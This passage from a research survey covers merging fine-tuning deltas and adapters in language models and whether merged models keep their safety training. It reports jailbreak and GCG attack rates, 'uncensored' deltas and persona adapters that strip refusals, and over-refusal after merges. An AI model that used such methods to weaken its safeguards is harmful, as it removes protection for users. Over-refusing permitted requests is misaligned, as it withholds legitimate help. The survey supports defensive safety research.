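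Low-rank adapters may be especially likely to use a direction that already exists in the model. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Low-rank LoRA made 3.4% of answers misaligned and shifted the activations towards a persona direction. Full fine-tuning on the same data made 0.3% misaligned and shifted the activations the other way. They think a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate habit, so it uses the existing persona instead. This depends on the data, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced broad misalignment in about 24% of answers.

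They also found that trying to keep a persona direction out of training can increase misalignment. When they subtracted a fixed amount of the direction from the activations during training on the medical advice, instead of projecting it out, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. Subtracting random vectors of the same size did not raise it. This is probably because training changes the weights to compensate for a fixed subtraction, and the compensation remains when the subtraction stops. A projection sets the component to zero whatever the earlier layers do, so compensating has no benefit. The inoculation adapters of Riché and colleagues use the same effect in reverse by adding the unwanted trait during training.

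### When trait directions align

Suppose an operator wants to make a model warmer and less sycophantic. Let u and w be the activation directions for warmth and sycophancy, each of length one, with cosine similarity c. Treat the strength of each trait as the activation's component along its direction. Adding u raises warmth by 1 and sycophancy by c. If the operator then subtracts kw, the total changes are

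warmth: 1 − kc
sycophancy: c − k

Lowering sycophancy to one unit below its original level takes k = 1 + c, which leaves a change in warmth of 1 − c − c². With perpendicular directions (c = 0), the model keeps the full unit of extra warmth. It keeps 0.61 units at c = 0.3 and only 0.25 at c = 0.5. At c = 0.9, the model ends up colder than it started. If the directions are opposed, adding warmth also lowers sycophancy and subtracting sycophancy also adds warmth, so at c = −0.5 warmth rises by 1.25 units.

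The operator can compensate by adding more of u. Unless the directions are parallel, some edit raises warmth by exactly 1 and leaves sycophancy unchanged. The shortest such edit has length 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the directions, which gives 1.05 at c = 0.3 and 2.3 at c = 0.9. If general damage grows with the square of an edit's size, as the second-order approximation for weight edits suggests, separating two traits does about 10% more damage at a cosine of 0.3 than when the directions are perpendicular, and about five times as much at 0.9.

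Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give a more formal version that allows for small departures from linearity. They conclude that suppressing one trait while keeping another is easiest when the two traits' directions are perpendicular or opposed, and gets harder as they align. Combining two traits is harder when they are opposed, because they work against each other. Aligned traits reinforce each other, so the second needs a smaller adjustment.

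The conclusion about aligned traits is less well supported than the rest. The theorem shows that subtraction can work for perpendicular and opposed directions, but for aligned ones it covers only small additions of the second trait. The claim that subtraction gets harder appears in a remark after the theorem, and Ma and colleagues' experiments do not test it because they are about the stability of personality measurements. The toy calculation supports the remark, but only where the model responds roughly linearly.

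### Linearised fine-tuning

Deltas can interact even when their directions are perpendicular, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, both equal to 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. If one delta raises the first weight by 0.5 and another raises the second by 0.5, each alone increases the output by 0.5, but together they increase it by 1.25, because 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. For the same reason, subtracting a delta may not have the opposite effect of adding it. A single delta that raises both weights by 0.5 increases the output by 1.25 when added, but subtracting it gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a decrease of only 0.75.

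Linearised fine-tuning, also known as tangent-space fine-tuning, removes these interactions. It replaces the network f with a first-order approximation around the base weights:

f_lin(x; θ_0 + τ) = f(x; θ_0) + J(x)τ

Here J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to every weight, computed at the base model, and training adjusts only τ. The effects of two deltas now add exactly, because J(x)(τ_1 + τ_2) = J(x)τ_1 + J(x)τ_2, and subtracting a delta exactly reverses its effect. In the tiny network, the first delta gives 2 when added and 0 when subtracted.

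*A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026) assumes that ordinary networks are approximately linear in their weights when deltas are small. Sun and colleagues' low-openness delta lowered openness both when they added it and when they subtracted it. If the model were linear in its weights and the questionnaire score linear in the model's outputs, subtracting the delta would have raised openness, so at least one of these conditions failed with the delta at full strength.

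Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) note in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* that the linear version roughly doubles the computation for both training and use, and that a linearised model may learn individual tasks less well. They train a linearised teacher and an ordinary student side by side, and train the student to match the teacher's last hidden layer. They compare the two at many points between the base weights and the current ones, so that the student learns to respond evenly as the delta grows. The finished student runs as fast as an ordinary model and does better than its teacher in their tests, although training still takes more computation than usual.

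### Weight disentanglement

Exact addition doesn't stop one delta from affecting the prompts that another delta is meant for. If J(x)τ_2 is large on the first delta's prompts, a linearised merge still changes the answers to them. Researchers call the stronger property weight disentanglement, an idea that Sommariva and colleagues trace to work by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues in 2023. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* defines it for a set of tasks, each with its own inputs:

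f(x; θ_0 + Σ α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ_0 + α_i τ_i) if x belongs to task i
f(x; θ_0 + Σ α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ_0) if x belongs to none of the tasks

Ideally, a delta for reading house numbers would have no effect on pictures of traffic signs, and the model would give the base model's answer for a picture of a cat. One can measure how far a pair of deltas falls short of this ideal by counting how often the merged model's prediction differs from that of the model with only the relevant delta. Sommariva and colleagues find far fewer such differences in image models trained with their method than in those trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

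The definition suits skills better than dispositions. Warmth and brevity should both affect the reply to the same prompt, so their inputs are not separate. For a prompt that belongs to two tasks, the formula above gives two conflicting answers. The version in *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* instead adds the two models' complete outputs, which counts the base model's contribution twice. A more useful goal for traits is for the merged model's change from the base to equal the sum of the two separate changes. A linearised model achieves this for its outputs, but nobody can read warmth directly from them, so the trait scores could still interact.

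The usual way to enforce disentanglement has a similar problem. Sommariva and colleagues penalise a delta for changing the model's activations on a broad reference collection, which for language is 100,000 samples of web text. This makes sense for a skill that the reference text rarely calls for. But a warmth delta is supposed to change the replies to most messages, so penalising changes on general conversation would weaken the trait as well as its side effects. The trainer would have to choose reference prompts where the trait should make no difference, such as questions with a single factual answer.

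### Confining a delta to part of the network

Lin and colleagues take a different approach in their work of May 2026. They limit where in the network a delta can act, by multiplying it entry by entry with a mask M of zeros and ones:

W = W_base + M⊙ΔW

Wherever M is zero, the weight has its base value. Each row and each column of the matrix has a gate, and an entry of the delta is kept only if the gates for its row and column are both open. If half the row gates and half the column gates are open, a quarter of the entries are kept.

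Training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the loss on the behaviour's training examples within a fixed budget. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is below the budget and eases when the loss goes over, so the model can recover. The surviving entries of ΔW keep training at the same time, so their values can differ from those in the original delta. This joint training allowed 2.4 to 2.9 times as much sparsity as learning the mask alone. Lin and colleagues call the surviving part a sparse carrier.

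The experiments tested three behaviours on four chat models: answering "I don't know" to everything, refusing harmful requests, and writing in the style of Shakespeare. The last column shows each behaviour with the input vectors that cancel the delta's effect.

| Behaviour and model | Share of mask set to zero | Base | Ordinary fine-tuning | Sparse carrier | Carrier cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
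| Fixed answer, Qwen3-0.6B | 78% | 0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Fixed answer, DeepSeek-8B | 73% | 0% | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| Fixed answer, Mistral-7B | 77% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Fixed answer, Vicuna-7B | 38% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Refusal, Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 32% | 94% | 88.5% | 37% |
| Refusal, DeepSeek-8B | 81% | 47.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 56.5% |
| Refusal, Mistral-7B | 59% | 25.5% | 100% | 97.5% | 69% |
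| Refusal, Vicuna-7B | 84% | 76.5% | 99% | 98% | 74.5% |
| Style (0–5), Qwen3-0.6B | 41% | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Style (0–5), DeepSeek-8B | 55% | 0.01 | 1.73 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Style (0–5), Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.07 | 1.75 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Style (0–5), Vicuna-7B | 30% | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Carriers captured the fixed answer almost perfectly and refusal nearly as well, preserving 91 to 97% of the gain from fine-tuning. For style, they preserved only 28 to 66%, even though they used more of the network. Style is the closest of the three to a personality trait, because it affects every sentence and has no single telltale phrase. Even with ordinary fine-tuning, style scores never exceeded 1.75 out of 5, so the experiment provides little evidence about strong styles.

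Cancelling the carrier worked in most cases, but Mistral still refused 69% of harmful requests, compared with 25.5% originally. Anyone who has the base weights doesn't need this method, since closing every gate restores the base model exactly, just as detaching an adapter does.

The carrier also seems to have fewer side effects than ordinary fine-tuning. In all four models, the refusal carrier left accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU closer to the base model's than ordinary fine-tuning for refusal did. Fine-tuning lowered Mistral's score from 59.8% to 50.1%, while the carrier lowered it only to 57.0%. In Qwen, fine-tuning raised the score from 40.3% to 46.0%, while the score with the carrier was 42.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently makes some changes that the behaviour doesn't need, and limiting the size of the delta removes some of them.

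Lin and colleagues also applied the cancelling procedure to ordinary fine-tuned models. In all six comparisons, the model with a carrier was closer to the base model's output probabilities afterwards. For refusal in Vicuna, the KL divergence from the base was 0.014 with a carrier and 0.363 without one. The comparison is less fair for style, because the style carriers had lost part of the behaviour before cancelling.

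Each experiment involved only one behaviour, so we don't know whether carriers would make merging easier. Training doesn't choose the gates at random, so if two traits use the same direction in the base model, their carriers may well end up on the same channels. They could then collide more often than two random masks that each keep a quarter of the entries, which would overlap in only about 6% of positions. Even carriers in separate places can interact, because later layers process the output of earlier ones.

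A compact carrier also makes a behaviour easier to attack. Lin and colleagues warn that their method could help someone weaken a model's refusals, and suggest leaving a safety delta spread out or not releasing the sparse version. A developer might therefore want a compact carrier for a personality trait but not for refusal.

### Adapters confined to a domain

An adapter can also be limited by subject. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PALETTE*, train adapters that change how readily a model refuses requests in one professional field, for users whom the provider has authorised. The same construction could apply to other behaviours. Let h be the original output of one block of the network, and s a fixed shift that produces the desired change. Training pushes the adapted block towards

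h + s for prompts inside the domain
h for all other prompts

The second line makes weight disentanglement an explicit part of the training target. If each adapter has almost no effect outside its own domain, the provider can add several together with little interference.

This requires a more selective adapter than the trait adapters Gröger and colleagues studied, because a constant push would affect every prompt. The adapter has to act only on prompts in its domain, and it learns the domain's boundary from examples. Tan and colleagues therefore do a short trial run, find the prompts outside the domain whose answers changed most, and emphasise them in the full training.

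In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, adding two adapters together changed behaviour in both target domains and left other domains mostly unchanged. Closely related domains were harder to separate. In one test, an adapter for one scientific field reduced refusals in a related field from 93% to 75%, although refusals of general harmful requests fell only from 99% to 98%. When the training data left out a closely related domain, the change spread to it, but leaving out distant domains made little difference. Tan and colleagues add that adapters for closely related domains may conflict when merged.

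For a disposition, the trainer first has to decide what counts as outside the domain. With a warmth adapter, the trainer could choose prompts that call for factual corrections and train the adapter to preserve the model's original activations on them. The model would then become friendlier in general but still correct a user who names the wrong capital of France. Nobody has shown that this works for warmth. It would probably leave some replies noticeably cooler than others, and a message that contains both grief and a factual mistake would be hard to classify.

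### What the trainer has to do

Linearised training and domain-confined adapters both depend on choices made before or during fine-tuning, so someone who downloads a finished adapter can't add these properties by rearranging its weights. They would have to train a replacement, using suitable examples of the trait and of everything the trait should not affect. An adapter's maker may have little reason to do this, since an ordinary adapter takes less work to produce and looks just as good in a demonstration of the trait.

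Sparse carriers have fewer requirements, because the method of Lin and colleagues starts from a finished delta, so anyone with the base weights, the fine-tuned weights and examples of the behaviour could try it. The examples determine which behaviour the loss budget protects. Suppose a buyer compresses a friendly adapter that also agrees with users' mistakes, and uses only friendly small talk as examples. The mask may drop the sycophancy because the examples don't require it, or keep it because both traits use the same channels. The buyer would have to test the compressed adapter for sycophancy to find out.

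## Whether merging preserves safety

Most chat models have learned to refuse harmful requests before anyone merges a new delta into them. Whether the merged model still refuses depends on what the delta contains. Someone may add a mathematics delta to a model that refuses reliably, a safety delta to a model that has stopped refusing, or a persona delta, such as one trained on a film villain, whose training data had nothing to do with refusal. Each case needs its own evidence, because results from a mathematics delta are weak evidence about a persona delta.

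In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that a merge can be unsafe if just one of the merged models is misaligned. To address this, they generated examples of safe behaviour and used them to optimise the merge, a process that has to be repeated for every new merge. They measured safety with fixed harmful prompts. Their work left open whether a merge is safe when none of the merged models is misaligned, and whether it stays safe when an attacker tries other prompts.

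### Adding a skill to an aligned model

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined both questions in *When Skills Meet Safety*, a benchmark of 120 merged models published in August. They started from three chat models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and added either a mathematics delta or an "uncensored" delta to each. The uncensored delta came from a public copy of the model with its refusals removed. They used four merge methods, including TIES and TIES combined with DARE, and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1. They sent each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as a successful attack only if two judge models both classified it as unsafe.

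The table shows the static attack success rate of each original model and the range across its merges.

| Model | Original | With mathematics delta | With uncensored delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 8.3–18.0% | 24.2–61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 6.0–8.3% | 17.7–55.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 50.0–66.5% | 50.7–65.2% |

The uncensored delta made all three models less safe, as Hammoud and colleagues would have predicted. Qwen and Llama scored as safer with the mathematics delta, but this is largely a scoring artefact. Most of the difference comes from requests for copyrighted text, and the answers that the judges had flagged pass an official check for verbatim copying. The mathematics delta therefore did no visible harm to the safety of these two models, but it probably didn't improve it much either.

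Mistral complied with almost half of the requests before any merge, and all 40 of its merges were worse than the original. Adding mathematics did about as much damage as adding the uncensored delta. Ma and colleagues conclude that any merge makes a weakly aligned model lose some of its refusals, while a strongly aligned model can tolerate a harmless delta. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the benchmark includes only one weakly aligned model.

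The merge method made almost no difference. For a given model, delta and coefficient, the four methods gave rates within 3.5 percentage points of one another. Someone worried about safety therefore gains little by switching from plain addition to TIES, and should look instead at the delta and the model receiving it.

A delta trained on harmless data can also weaken refusal. When Ma and colleagues added a delta trained on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, Qwen's static rate rose from 20% to 28%. A programming delta raised it only to 24%. One possible reason is that general instruction data teach a model to answer nearly anything, whereas mathematics and programming problems don't resemble harmful requests.

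People sometimes merge a chat model with its pretrained version, the model before it was trained to follow instructions. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) studies such merges as a way to make a model's confidence match its accuracy. As the share of pretrained weights grew, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell until they levelled off near the pretrained model's. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat, at 60 to 62% for Qwen. The paper argues that these merges pose no new risk to the public because the pretrained model is already available and any merge is at least as safe as that model. But a merge isn't guaranteed to be as safe, because it could follow instructions much better than the pretrained model while refusing much less often than the chat model, which might make it more useful for harm than either.

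### Static and adaptive tests

Ma and colleagues tested the models against adaptive attacks, running GCG on 50 of their 400 requests and checking some of the models with PAIR and Crescendo. They also tried a set of well-known public jailbreak prompts and kept the answer that looked least like a refusal. These prompts are not tuned to the model, which makes this a harder static test rather than an adaptive one.

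The table gives the attack success rate for three more models before and after adding a mathematics delta at a coefficient of 0.6. The Llama figure for jailbreak prompts covers several mathematics merges.

| Model | Static requests | Public jailbreak prompts | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 10% | 76% → 70% | 48% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% → 14% | 54% → 70% | 20% → 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% → 2% | 64% → 60% | 0% → 4% |
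| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% → 8% | merged: 22–24% | 22% → 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% → 14% | 16% → 14% | 28% → 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% → 65% | not compared | 50% → 54% |

The merged versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama looked similarly safe in the static test, with rates of 10% and 8%. With the jailbreak prompts, Qwen complied with 70% of requests and Llama with less than a quarter. When Ma and colleagues gave GCG five times as many search steps, Llama stayed at 12% while Qwen rose to 40%. Gemma was the safest of the six models in the static test, but the jailbreak prompts worked on 60% of requests.

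Most of this weakness existed before the merge. Gemma's rate with the jailbreak prompts was already 64%, and Qwen2.5-7B's was 76%. The main exception is Qwen2.5-14B, whose rate rose from 54% to 70% after the merge. That is a difference of eight requests out of 50, and its rate under GCG fell, so the rise may be due to chance. On this evidence, a merged model's resistance to attack comes mostly from the original model, and a static test can't show how much of it the merged model has.

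Ma and colleagues had planned to make a uniform gap between static and adaptive results their main finding if it averaged more than 15 points. They openly report abandoning this plan when the gap averaged 20 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 3 for Llama and 1 for Mistral. Their narrower conclusion that static results don't predict adaptive ones is well supported for the three main models.

It is less clear which of the other models are robust. Phi-4-mini resisted the jailbreak prompts but did worse than Gemma under GCG. Ma and colleagues think that a short GCG run works poorly on some models for reasons unrelated to safety, and they don't use it to rank these three. A low success rate for one attack may therefore mean only that the attack works poorly on that model. A high rate is more informative, and finding one can take little effort. For the merged Qwen2.5-7B, a single public prompt did as well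 as the whole set.

Other work finds that merging keeps a model safe. In *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), the aim was to teach Gemma-3 two languages with little written text, Chichewa and Māori. They trained a language expert from the pretrained model and then merged it with the official chat version:

θ = θ_0 + α(θ_chat − θ_0) + β(θ_expert − θ_0)

Here θ_0 is the pretrained model, the first delta contains the developer's instruction and safety training, and the second contains the new language. The merged models closely matched Gemma-3's scores for bias and toxicity, while the language experts did worse without the merge. This shows that an alignment delta can restore safe behaviour that further training has weakened. It doesn't conflict with the results of Ma and colleagues, because bias and toxicity tests don't measure whether a model withstands an attacker.

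### Adding a safety delta

One can also use the same idea deliberately to restore a model's lost refusals, by training a safety delta and adding it to the model. Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* that fusing adapters cut the rate of harmful answers by 42%.

Restoring safety can undo the improvement an adapter was trained to provide. In *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), the test adapters were trained on 20,000 examples, of which 19,000 taught a model to follow detailed instructions and 1,000 were unsafe answers. In Llama-3.2-3B, this training raised the instruction-following score from 73.6% to 83.0%, but also raised the static attack success rate from 2.7% to 60.6%. The researchers then applied RESTA, a method proposed by Bhardwaj, Do and Poria in 2024, which adds a safety delta to the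 damaged model. Attack success fell to 5.2%, but instruction-following fell to 66.5%, below its level before any training. They used a fixed coefficient of 0.5 for the delta, and a smaller one might have struck a better balance.

A model can also become too ready to refuse, and it will then score well on a test that contains only harmful requests. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that standard merging methods could not resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

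In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (July 2026), Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B. One learned to label medical prompts with one of four levels of harm, and the other learned to refuse disguised harmful requests. They then merged the copies with equal weights. Ideally, the merged model would recognise degrees of harm and refuse when necessary.

| Model | Harm level labelled correctly | Disguised attacks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
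|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to label | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All the merged models kept the refusal behaviour, but none kept the labelling behaviour. With DARE and TIES, the merged model refused 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original. This merge would still have looked best to a developer who used only the metric in the middle column.

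The two deltas were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not cancel each other. The refusal delta was four to five times as long as the other in every layer, so it made up about 95% of the merged delta's squared length. TIES favours the longer delta both when it trims entries and when it elects signs, and it chose the refusal delta's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

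Choudhary and colleagues suspected that the refusal delta was longer because it came from about 29 times as much data. They retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, the same number as the labelling model, and merged again. Labelling accuracy was 10.5% with plain averaging and 0.4% with TIES, so the amount of data was not the whole explanation. With DARE and TIES, accuracy rose to 20.0%, but the model refused only 29.2% of attacks and answered 92.4% of harmless prompts. Both rates nearly match the original model's, so this merge had lost the refusal training.

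The deltas' sizes explain the TIES results better than the plain averaging results, because averaging halves both deltas regardless of size. Perhaps the labelling habit doesn't work at half strength. Testing the labelling delta alone at half strength would show whether the refusal delta causes the failure.

The study's title says that refusal "overwrites recognition", which may go too far. Guessing among four labels would score about 25%, but the original model scored 0.3%, so a score near zero mostly means that the model didn't give a label in the required form. A merged model that answers "I can't help with that" scores zero even if it can tell how harmful the prompt is. The experiment shows that the model stopped reporting the level of harm, but showing that it stopped recognising it would require testing its internal activations.

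Merging several refusal adapters can make a model refuse requests it should answer. *Locket* (2025) describes adapters that lock particular features of a model by making it refuse to use them. After an ordinary merge, the model also refused to use features that should have been unlocked, and it replied "Sorry, sorry" to every prompt. The adapters all pushed the model towards refusal, so adding them counted that shared push several times. Adding personality deltas similarly multiplies the conversational habits they have in common.

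*Locket* solves this by limiting the merged adapter's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen an input. At each layer, the limit is the largest norm of any single adapter. If two adapters of norm 1 respond to the same input with the same output, their sum has norm 2, and the limit reduces it to 1. If they respond to perpendicular inputs with perpendicular outputs, their sum already has norm 1, and the limit changes nothing. The method therefore weakens a merge mainly where the adapters have similar effects.

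*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) warns that merging safety adapters with skill adapters can weaken refusal. An average score can hide this loss when the merged model retains several other skills. The paper recommends reporting the result for the worst-preserved behaviour as well as the average.

### Interpolating domain and alignment deltas

Several methods try to restore refusal without giving up the new skill. The simplest, MergeAlign, comes from Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*. It needs two models trained from the same starting point, one specialised in a field such as medicine and one aligned to be safe. MergeAlign interpolates between their deltas:

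θ = θ_0 + λτ_domain + (1 − λ)τ_alignment

Merging requires no further training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, another version of the paper, reports substantially better alignment for Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance, with little or no loss on tests in those fields.

As in Zou's merges, the coefficients sum to 1, so a stronger domain delta means a weaker alignment delta. The separate coefficients α and β in *BYOL* avoid this restriction, but both have to be tuned. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* examined sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights and found that merging for alignment can make their text degenerate even when overall performance seems to improve, so test scores may not reveal the loss of quality.

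### Replacing only the layers that drifted

Interpolation changes the whole model, including layers where the new skill did no harm. Djuhera and colleagues, in *SafeMERGE*, use a more selective procedure:

1. Compare each fine-tuned layer with safe behaviour, using a cosine similarity.
2. Leave the layer alone if the similarity is high enough.
3. Otherwise merge it with the corresponding layer of a safety-aligned model.

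The procedure was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on school mathematics or medical questions. The models consistently produced fewer harmful outputs than they did with the other defences, usually without a significant loss of skill. However, the procedure treats each layer as a unit, so if a layer contains both the skill and the damage to refusal, restoring its safety also removes some of the skill.

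Ma and colleagues tried a version of this method on Qwen2.5-7B after adding the uncensored delta at a coefficient of 0.6. The method cancelled the delta entirely in 57 of the model's 339 weight blocks. The static attack success rate fell from 46% to 17%, slightly below the original model's 20%, and mathematics accuracy stayed at about 80%. The method selected the same 57 blocks at three different thresholds, so the damage was easy to locate in this case.

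### Projecting a delta off a safety subspace

A finer edit removes part of a delta within each layer. Ma and colleagues call their version SubSafe-Merge. They first subtract a model whose refusals someone has removed from the original model. For each weight matrix, they find the few output directions that account for most of this difference, and call them the safety subspace. If the columns of U are these directions, the corrected delta is

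τ′ = τ − UUᵀτ

The second term is the part of the delta that writes along the safety directions. Subtracting it leaves the rest of the delta unchanged, so a skill should survive if it uses other directions. The mathematics and programming deltas had only about 0.1% of their squared length inside the safety subspace, whereas the uncensored delta had 99%.

The table shows the result of adding the uncensored delta at a coefficient of 0.6, without and with the correction.

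| Model | Static: original | Static: merged → corrected | GCG: original | GCG: merged → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 46% → 18% | 48% | 54% → 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 31% → 18% | 22% | 34% → 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 59% → 48% | 50% | 68% → 66% |

Mathematics scores stayed within two points of the uncorrected merge. But the correction can't make a fragile model robust. The public jailbreak prompts worked on 76% of requests to both the original and the corrected Qwen, so the fall to 36% under GCG is probably peculiar to that attack and not a real improvement.

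This was also an easy case because the uncensored delta and the safety subspace came from models edited with the same recipe, which partly explains their 99% overlap. Ma and colleagues then merged a different uncensored model, produced by ordinary fine-tuning. Its delta had only 0.1% of its squared length in the subspace, about as much as the delta for a harmless skill. The merge raised Qwen's static rate to 47%, and the correction lowered it only to 45%. With a third model, whose overlap was 32%, the correction lowered the rate from 62% to 42%. The correction did not reduce the milder damage from the Alpaca delta.

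Projection therefore removes very little skill, but it repairs only the kind of damage used to define the subspace. A small overlap with that subspace is not evidence that a delta is harmless.

### Correcting a trained adapter

CSULoRA, the method of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, works on a finished LoRA adapter and returns another of the same rank. It estimates a safety subspace in a different way, from the change between a pretrained model and its aligned chat version. The procedure then has four steps for each weight matrix:

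1. Find the main input directions and the main output directions of that change.
2. Split the adapter's delta into four blocks, according to whether its input and output sides lie inside or outside these directions.
3. Keep the block that lies inside on both sides, and shrink the other three.
4. Convert the result back to LoRA form, discarding whatever doesn't fit the original rank.

Let E_b be the squared length of block b, and E_in that of the block the method keeps whole. Each of the other blocks is multiplied by

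γ_b = 1/(1 + E_b/E_ref), where E_ref = E_in + 0.05 ΣE

The sum covers all four blocks. Suppose the inside block has 10% of the delta's squared length, the two mixed blocks have 15% each and the outside block has 60%. Then E_ref is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so each mixed block keeps half its size and the outside block keeps a fifth. The method shrinks the largest blocks the most, but never removes a block completely. Safe LoRA, an earlier method by Hsu and colleagues, projects selected layers fully onto the aligned subspace.

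The table gives static attack success, followed by the instruction-following score, for adapters trained on the mixture with 5% unsafe examples.

| Version | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.7% / 73.6% | 2.5% / 76.5% |
| Uncorrected adapter | 60.6% / 83.0% | 48.9% / 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% / 80.9% | 4.0% / 85.1% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% / 79.2% | 1.4% / 85.8% |

In Llama, CSULoRA removed almost all the harmful compliance and kept 60% of the improvement in following instructions. In Gemma, it kept the whole improvement. Safe LoRA worked well in Gemma but not at all in Llama. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran it with its default threshold, so its failure in Llama may be a tuning problem.

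The subspace probably isn't specific to safety, because the change from a pretrained model to a chat model also contains everything else the developer taught, including how to follow instructions. The test skill was following instructions, which may be what such a subspace protects, so a delta for an unrelated skill could lose more. The safety tests were also static, and refusals were identified using a list of common refusal phrases. The results of Ma and colleagues suggest that a rate of 1.7% on such a test is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

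If a provider controls the fine-tuning, it can prevent some of the damage instead of correcting it afterwards. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) attaches a temporary adapter while the user's own adapter trains, so that the user's adapter absorbs less harmful behaviour, much as inoculation adapters do. It then removes the parts of a safety adapter that would interfere with what the user's adapter learned, and merges in the rest. The harmfulness score was 8.4, compared with 18.0 for Safe LoRA, and accuracy on the user's task was 77.5%, compared with 63.3%. Some general merge methods made the model slightly safer still but reduced accuracy more clearly. The main limitation of *Jailbreak to Protect* is that it can't help with an adapter that someone else has already trained.

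### Persona deltas and refusal

No published study seems to have directly tested a safety adapter merged with a persona adapter. The closest studies combine personality adapters with each other, or train a persona and then measure refusal. *Persona Cartography*, for example, scales, inverts and combines adapters for the Big Five traits in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and uses them to reduce some common faults in model behaviour.

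The best evidence on refusal comes from Zhao, Hu and colleagues (*Beware of Your Po!*, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on each of 95 characters, from Stephen Hawking to the horror-film killer Freddy Krueger. The average refusal rate on a list of harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%. They directly measured the effect of one persona delta at full strength, so the effects of using other strengths or merging in other deltas have to be inferred.

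The loss depended heavily on the character. The refusal rate fell to 23.5% for Freddy Krueger and 44.7% for Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, but only to 88.9% for Hawking and 94.0% for a fictional Queen Catherine. These rates may exaggerate the danger of the villains because the judge model checked only whether an answer explicitly rejected the request. A menacing reply in character would count as compliance even if it gave no useful help.

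The results also depended on the original model. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on ten of the characters and tested them with plain harmful requests and with jailbreaks. The table shows the share of requests each model refused before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Plain requests refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% → 73.0% | 78.8% → 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% → 81.3% | 45.6% → 47.3% |
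| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% → 91.4% | 30.4% → 35.9% |

All three models refused fewer plain requests, but Qwen and Gemma refused slightly more jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to a loss of ability, since some of the jailbreaks disguise a request in a form that the role-playing models had become worse at reading. If so, a later merge that restored this ability might also restore the models' vulnerability to those jailbreaks.

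Training the persona more carefully avoids much of the damage. Zhao and colleagues identify the examples in each character's data that seem to encourage unsafe behaviour more than they teach the role. During fine-tuning, they penalise the model for moving away from its original answers on those examples. In Llama, this raised the refusal rate on plain requests from 73.0% to 87.1% without lowering the role-play score. With LoRA adapters, they report a safety loss of only about 1%.

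Adding a safety delta afterwards might not work as well. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* found that steering a model's activations towards a "compliant" persona suppresses refusal in the late layers. Putting the refusal signal back in those layers restored refusal, as did removing the persona's influence there, but putting the signal back in an earlier layer did not. This suggests that a safety delta that acts mainly in early layers might fail when merged with a compliant persona, even if it works well alone. The study changed activations, not weights, so this prediction still needs testing with real adapters.

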